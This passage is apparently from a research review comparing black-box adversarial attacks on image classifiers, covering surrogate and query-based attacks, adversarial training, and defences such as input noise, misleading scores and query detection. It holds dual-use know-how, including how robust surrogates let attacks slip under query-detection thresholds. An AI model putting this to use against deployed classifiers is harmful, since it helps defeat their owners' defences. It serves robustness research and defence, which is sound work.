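Surrogate-assisted attacks performed best among both score-based and label-only attacks. Among the score-based attacks, MCG was best in targeted and untargeted tests, with P-RGF close behind. BASES and CG-Attack also reached high success rates sooner than any attack without a surrogate, the strongest of which were Square Attack and SignHunter. Among the label-only attacks, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four settings.

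The choice of test images had little effect on these results. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, the attacks ranked in the same order each time. Results varied much more between individual images, and some needed many queries whichever attack was used. Plots of the target's decision boundaries suggest that these images lie unusually far from any boundary.

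The advantage of a surrogate may disappear at very small perturbation budgets, although the paper reports one at every budget. At 1/255, the reported success rate is 31% for both MCG, the best attack at that budget, and Square Attack. At 32/255, every score-based attack except NES succeeded on all images, so those attacks can be ranked only by the number of queries they used.

### Fairness to attacks without a surrogate

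Ranking attacks by query count leaves out the work of obtaining a surrogate. That is reasonable if the attacker can download a suitable network, but an attacker with an unusual target may not find one. For that attacker, the useful ranking is among attacks that need no surrogate, such as Square Attack and SignHunter.

The label-only ranking is especially hard to interpret. Of the 13 label-only attacks, Zheng and colleagues describe only CISA as using a surrogate. They conclude that combining a surrogate with queries is the most promising approach, but with only one such attack, it is impossible to tell how much of its lead comes from the surrogate and how much from its search, which also adapts its step sizes and sampling. The benchmark also includes no attacks from after 2023. In the targeted attacks that Xu and colleagues later tested, a better search without a surrogate beat the versions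 with one.

The comparison between MCG and Square Attack is more informative. MCG can finish with Square Attack, so comparing the two comes close to testing the same search with and without a prior. This measures how much the prior helps, but gives little evidence of whether MCG uses a surrogate better than simpler methods do, such as the transferred start that put Square Attack ahead of ODS-RGF.

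A fairer design would run each attack twice, once without a surrogate and once starting from the same transferred image. The difference between the two runs would show how much the starting point helps, and the differences among the second runs would show which attacks make further use of the surrogate.

### Running time instead of iterations

Transfer attacks make no queries while they build an image, so researchers usually compare them after the same number of iterations. In *SoK*, Suya and colleagues argued for comparing them by running time on the attacker's computer instead. One iteration can take far longer in one attack than in another, and an attacker with time left can run more iterations.

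The settings in RobustBlack, the benchmark by Djilani and colleagues, show how large the difference can be. Every attack in this table runs for ten iterations.

| Attack | What one iteration computes | Surrogate evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | One gradient | 10 |
| Variance tuning with momentum | One gradient at the image and five nearby | 60 |
| Admix | Gradients at 15 scaled mixtures with other images | 150 |

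MI-FGSM could run about 150 iterations in the time Admix takes to run ten. A limit on the number of iterations therefore favours attacks that do more computation in each one.

Extra time does not help every attack. In BlackboxBench, most transfer attacks improved until about 50 iterations and then levelled off, but MI-FGSM and its relatives did best at ten and got worse after that. Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to the momentum term accumulating too many old gradients. With a smaller step size, the results of these attacks at 50 iterations came close to or exceeded those at ten. A fair comparison by time would therefore have to tune each attack for the time allowed.

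Even this pattern depends on the test. When Djilani and colleagues raised MI-FGSM from 10 to 50 iterations at a budget of 16/255, its success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 88.79% to 93.79%. Their budget was about twice as large, and their surrogate, a wider ResNet-50, closely resembled the target.

Running time also has to include preparation. Some of the strongest transfer attacks in BlackboxBench retrain the surrogate first, although an attacker can spread that work over many images. Running time also depends on the hardware and how well the code is written, so a count of gradient evaluations is a useful second measure.

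### What adversarial training does to transfer

Most of the tests described so far attack undefended networks. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on adversarial images. For a network with parameters θ, it solves

minimise 𝔼[max L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] over θ

At each step, the defender runs a PGD-style attack to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts θ to classify the result correctly.

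Djilani and colleagues tested 13 attacks against nine models trained this way or with related methods. They chose the models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Each untargeted attack used 5,000 ImageNet images and an l∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 common in transfer research. The table compares results for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, both attacked using only ordinary surrogates.

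| Attack | Surrogates | Query limit | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | None used | 57.77% | 1.53% |
| LGV | 1 | None used | 90.11% | 1.33% |
| BASES | 10 | A few dozen | 81.08% | 2.83% |
| TREMBA | 4 | About 4,000 | 89.56% | 3.56% |
| Square Attack | None | 1,000 | 79.04% | 16.06% |

LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves copies along the way and attacks the copies. The paper's headline result is that LGV fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence from 2020. Those two figures come from different architectures, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The table above holds the architecture fixed, and the fall is just as steep. (Another table in the paper puts LGV at 2.92% on the same robust ResNet-50, which makes no practical difference.)

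Square Attack was weaker than TREMBA against the ordinary network, but against the robust one it succeeded more than four times as often, with a quarter of the queries. TREMBA searches only among perturbations that its decoder learned from ordinary networks, and few of those seem to work on a robust network, so a prior that restricts the search can be worse than no prior.

The surrogate-based attacks still had low success rates with four times as many steps or search iterations, with BASES reaching 2.56% and TREMBA 5.24%. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 helped more. TREMBA then fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 32.67% of images, compared with 15.16% for LGV and 13.76% for BASES.

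Adversarial training was much less effective in BlackboxBench. SignFlip succeeded there on more than 70% of images in targeted attacks on adversarially trained ResNets, while Djilani and colleagues found that it fooled a robust ResNet-50 on only 4.29%, even though their attack was untargeted and so easier. Looser attack limits explain much of the difference. BlackboxBench allowed 100,000 queries instead of 1,000 and a perturbation nearly twice as large. One of its two robust models had also been trained against very small perturbations, of 1/255. Adversarial training greatly weakens attacks limited to few queries and small perturbations, but attacks allowed more queries and larger perturbations can still succeed.

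Stronger training does not weaken all attacks for the same reason. Among three ResNets that differ mainly in size, Square Attack's success rate fell from 20.58% on the smallest to 15.09% on the largest, and the success of white-box attacks fell with it. The success rate of MI-FGSM, a transfer attack, stayed between 1.28% and 1.68%, with no trend. In the formula of Demontis and colleagues, a transferred step raises the target's loss by ε·‖g‖·α, where ε is the size of the perturbation, ‖g‖ is the steepness of the target's loss, and α is the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. A query-based attack without a surrogate depends on steepness, while a transfer attack also depends on alignment, which may already have been so poor here that steepness hardly mattered.

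### Matching a robust surrogate to a robust target

These defended models are public, so an attacker can use them as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with a robust WideResNet-101-2 and, for BASES and TREMBA, added a robust Swin-B, a mid-sized Swin Transformer. Each of the last three columns gives the success rate with ordinary surrogates, then with robust ones.

| Target | Square Attack, no surrogate | MI-FGSM | BASES | TREMBA |
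|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 79.04% | 51.62% → 15.96% | 81.08% → 17.94% | 89.56% → 67.54% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 20.58% | 0.98% → 12.44% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 4.06% → 10.58% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 8.56% | 0.60% → 9.67% | 1.16% → 12.02% | 1.47% → 4.94% |
| Robust Swin-L | 8.65% | 0.51% → 8.94% | 1.26% → 12.55% | 1.25% → 4.40% |

On Swin-L, the most robust single model in the test, BASES succeeded on 12.55% of images, ten times its rate with ordinary surrogates. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks with full access to the target, succeeded on 25.98%. BASES therefore reached nearly half of AutoAttack's success rate without that access, using a few dozen queries.

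The robust Swin-B came from the same research team as Swin-L and has the same kind of architecture, which could have inflated the result. But BASES also reached about 12% on the robust ResNet-18, which another team trained with a simpler method. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, still did better on that target.

To find the cause, Djilani and colleagues computed the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images for every pair of models. The gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the two robust models differed greatly in architecture and size. The value of a gradient prior grows with α², so doubling the alignment would roughly quadruple the number of random queries it replaces in an attack such as P-RGF. They did not run P-RGF in this test, so it is unknown how many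 queries the better alignment would save on robust targets.

Comparing LGV with another attack, GHOST, tests this explanation. LGV gained almost nothing from starting with the robust surrogate, rising only from 1.10% to 1.57% on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of the copies that LGV had made by training the surrogate further, and none had any robustness left. GHOST, which randomly rescales a network's shortcut connections without retraining it, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% on the same target, and ten of the network variants it produced kept an average accuracy of 51.54% under AutoAttack. The benefit thus depends on the surrogate's robustness at the time of the attack, not on how it was originally trained.

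BlackboxBench points to a difference in the patterns that ordinary and adversarially trained networks use. Zheng and colleagues split the models' gradients into spatial frequencies, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture. Ordinary networks were sensitive to most frequencies but not to some, including the very lowest. Adversarially trained networks were sensitive mainly to the frequencies that ordinary networks missed. An attack follows the surrogate's gradient, so most of its perturbation falls in frequencies to which the surrogate is sensitive but the other kind of network may not be.

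This also makes architecture a poor guide to choosing a surrogate. In one of the BlackboxBench transfer tests, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, not the normally trained ResNet-50. Among normally trained networks, adversarial images transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer.

Zheng and colleagues propose a different guide, adversarial divergence. They fit a generative model to the perturbations that fool each network in a pair and measure how much the two distributions differ. Pairs with low divergence had high transfer rates. However, an attacker would need far more queries to fit such a model to an unseen target than P-RGF uses to estimate alignment.

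### Do robust models make better surrogates in general?

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, makes the stronger claim that images crafted on adversarially trained models transfer better whether or not the target is robust. It chose four small surrogates and eight larger targets from 36 architectures, each with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack was momentum integrated gradients (MIG), which averages gradients over darker copies of the image, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

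| Surrogates | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The figures can be compared directly within a column, where the targets are the same, but not across a row, because the robust networks made more mistakes even on unaltered images. A robust EfficientNet-B7, for example, classified only 68.60% of them correctly.

In the first column, as in RobustBlack, a robust surrogate was far better against a robust target. In the second column, robust surrogates were also slightly better against ordinary targets, whereas in RobustBlack they lowered success on the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points on average.

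The degree of robustness probably explains the conflict. *Defense That Attacks* trained its robust models against perturbations of only 2/255 and then attacked with 16/255. These models had little resistance even at much smaller budgets. For example, a robust DenseNet-121 fell to 8.14% accuracy under PGD at 5/255. RobustBlack used a far more robust surrogate and an attack budget of 4/255. Earlier work that Djilani and colleagues discuss also found that mild adversarial training of the surrogate helped.

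Mild training may remove the quirks of a single network while leaving the weaknesses that ordinary networks share. *Defense That Attacks* offers weak evidence for this, from a few maps of the pixels that influence a network's prediction. In a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Neither paper varied the strength of the training while keeping everything else fixed, which would show where the benefit for ordinary targets turns into a loss.

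The best surrogate therefore depends on whether the target is robust, which the attacker may not know. A strongly robust surrogate helps against a robust target but hurts against an ordinary one. Some defences, such as the second-ranked model in RobustBlack, combine a robust network with an ordinary one. That model resisted AutoAttack slightly better than any other, but BASES with ordinary surrogates fooled it on 4.77% of images, nearly four times the attack's success rate on Swin-L. The model's ordinary network probably shares weaknesses with the attacker's surrogates.

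### Surrogates trained on other data

These three studies use the same image collections for surrogates and targets. Zheng and colleagues state that they hold the training data and objective fixed when they measure how architecture affects transfer. The fall in transfer from 90% to 1% in RobustBlack therefore occurred even though the attacker's surrogates covered all the target's labels and were trained on the same photographs.

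The earlier tests with mismatched surrogates suggest that differences in labels reduce a surrogate's usefulness more than differences in training images. Subspace Attack still saved many queries when its surrogates were trained on images that the targets had not seen, but CG-Attack and MCG lost most of their advantage when surrogates and targets shared no classes.

Neither experiment with separate labels represents a realistic attacker unfamiliar with the target very well. Both divided the classes of a single collection, so the attacker's and target's images still came from the same sources and were chosen and formatted in the same way. A company's private photographs could differ from public ones in subject, camera, cropping and labelling rules all at once.

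This is why the gaps identified in the survey by Suya and colleagues matter. Most of them concern attackers who have plenty of data that does not fully match the target's. UnivIntruder perhaps comes closest to this missing case, but it still needs the target's label names.

One could test this directly by training surrogates on a large public collection, attacking a model trained on separately gathered data, then repeating the attack with matched surrogates and reporting the alignment α in both cases. If α were only slightly lower with the unmatched surrogates, gradient priors would keep most of their value. If it fell to about 0.003, the level of a random direction, an attacker would do better with Square Attack.

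### Defences that disturb the answers

Adversarial training changes the network, while other defences make its outputs less useful to an attacker without changing the network. Random Noise Defense (RND), for example, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the network classifies it, which hides the small score differences that attackers use to estimate gradients.

In BlackboxBench, RND mostly raised the number of queries and reduced success rates only slightly. Against adversarially trained models, attacks used similar numbers of queries but succeeded far less often. RND also takes little compute because it needs no retraining, although Zheng and colleagues note that too much noise would lower accuracy on ordinary images.

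Noise should make a good gradient prior more valuable. If every pixel value receives noise with standard deviation ν, the noise alone changes the loss by roughly ν·‖g‖. A probe of length σ changes it by σ·‖g‖ times the cosine between the probe and the gradient. A probe along the gradient of a surrogate with α = 0.05 therefore produces a signal about 19 times as strong as a typical random probe does, with the same noise. Averaging repeated queries reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so the random probe needs about 376 times as many repeats to be equally reliable. P-RGF's earlier tests on a target that randomly resized its input were consistent with this.

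However, the noise makes it harder to check how good the surrogate is. P-RGF estimates α from measured slopes, and the noise affects all of them, so an attacker may trust a poor surrogate or ignore a good one.

A defender can instead randomise the network's hidden features. In their review of earlier work, Djilani and colleagues report that this protects better against query-based attacks than randomising the input, with little loss of accuracy. The same argument about signal and noise should apply, since the attacker still computes the surrogate's gradient on their own computer.

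Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) adjusts the network's output scores to steer score-based attacks in the wrong direction, while preserving accuracy on unaltered images. In BlackboxBench, it markedly reduced the success of these attacks, and did so within fewer queries than the other defences. It does not protect against attacks that use only labels.

AAA does not weaken a prior that supplies the whole perturbation, because a transferred image that already fools the target keeps its wrong label. It can weaken a prior that relies on scores for correction. Misleading scores could make P-RGF reverse a good direction, BASES raise the wrong surrogate's weight, or LeBA train its surrogate on false slopes. BlackboxBench does not test these failures separately, but MCG, which begins with a strong first guess, lost only 10% to 15% of its success under the defences tested and remained the best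 score-based attack.

### Detecting related queries

A third group of defences examines the sequence of queries. A query-based attack usually sends many slightly different copies of one image, which few ordinary users do. A stateful defence keeps a compact record of recent images, compares each new image with it, and flags or blocks an account that sends too many close matches. The classifier and its answers stay the same for everyone else. Innocent users can also send close matches, such as consecutive video frames, so the defender must choose a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms.

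Detection makes each query riskier for the attacker, so any prior that replaces queries becomes more useful. It most hinders attacks without a surrogate, especially those that use only labels and need thousands of queries. It does little against an image that transfers on the first attempt, because there are no earlier related queries to match it with.

Adversarial training covers much of that gap. With ordinary surrogates, transfer attacks fooled the robust ResNet-50 in RobustBlack on less than 3% of images, so for almost every image an attacker would need the long search that detection is designed to notice. Combining adversarial training with detection is less effective against an attacker with robust surrogates, since BASES then reached a success rate of about 12% with a few dozen queries. A detector with a threshold of hundreds of related images would miss those attacks.

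### Training settings that help against one attack and hurt against the other

A defender can also change a model's robustness by adjusting ordinary training settings, without adding a separate defence. *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, a study from November 2025, examined settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's parameters. Lowering the learning rate made models more robust to transferred images, but raising it made them more robust to query-based attacks.

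One possible reason comes from LGV, which trains surrogates at a high learning rate because the resulting networks have broader regions of low training loss and produce images that transfer better. A target trained that way may have a smoother loss, which gives query-based attacks a smaller slope to measure, but its gradient may also be more similar to those of other networks. A low learning rate would make the surrogate's gradient a worse guide but the target's own gradient easier to estimate.

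A model can therefore seem secure if its owner tests it against only one kind of attack. A lower learning rate makes a prior less useful but may let a search without one succeed with fewer queries, so the owner needs to test the model against transfer attacks, query-based attacks and attacks that combine the two.
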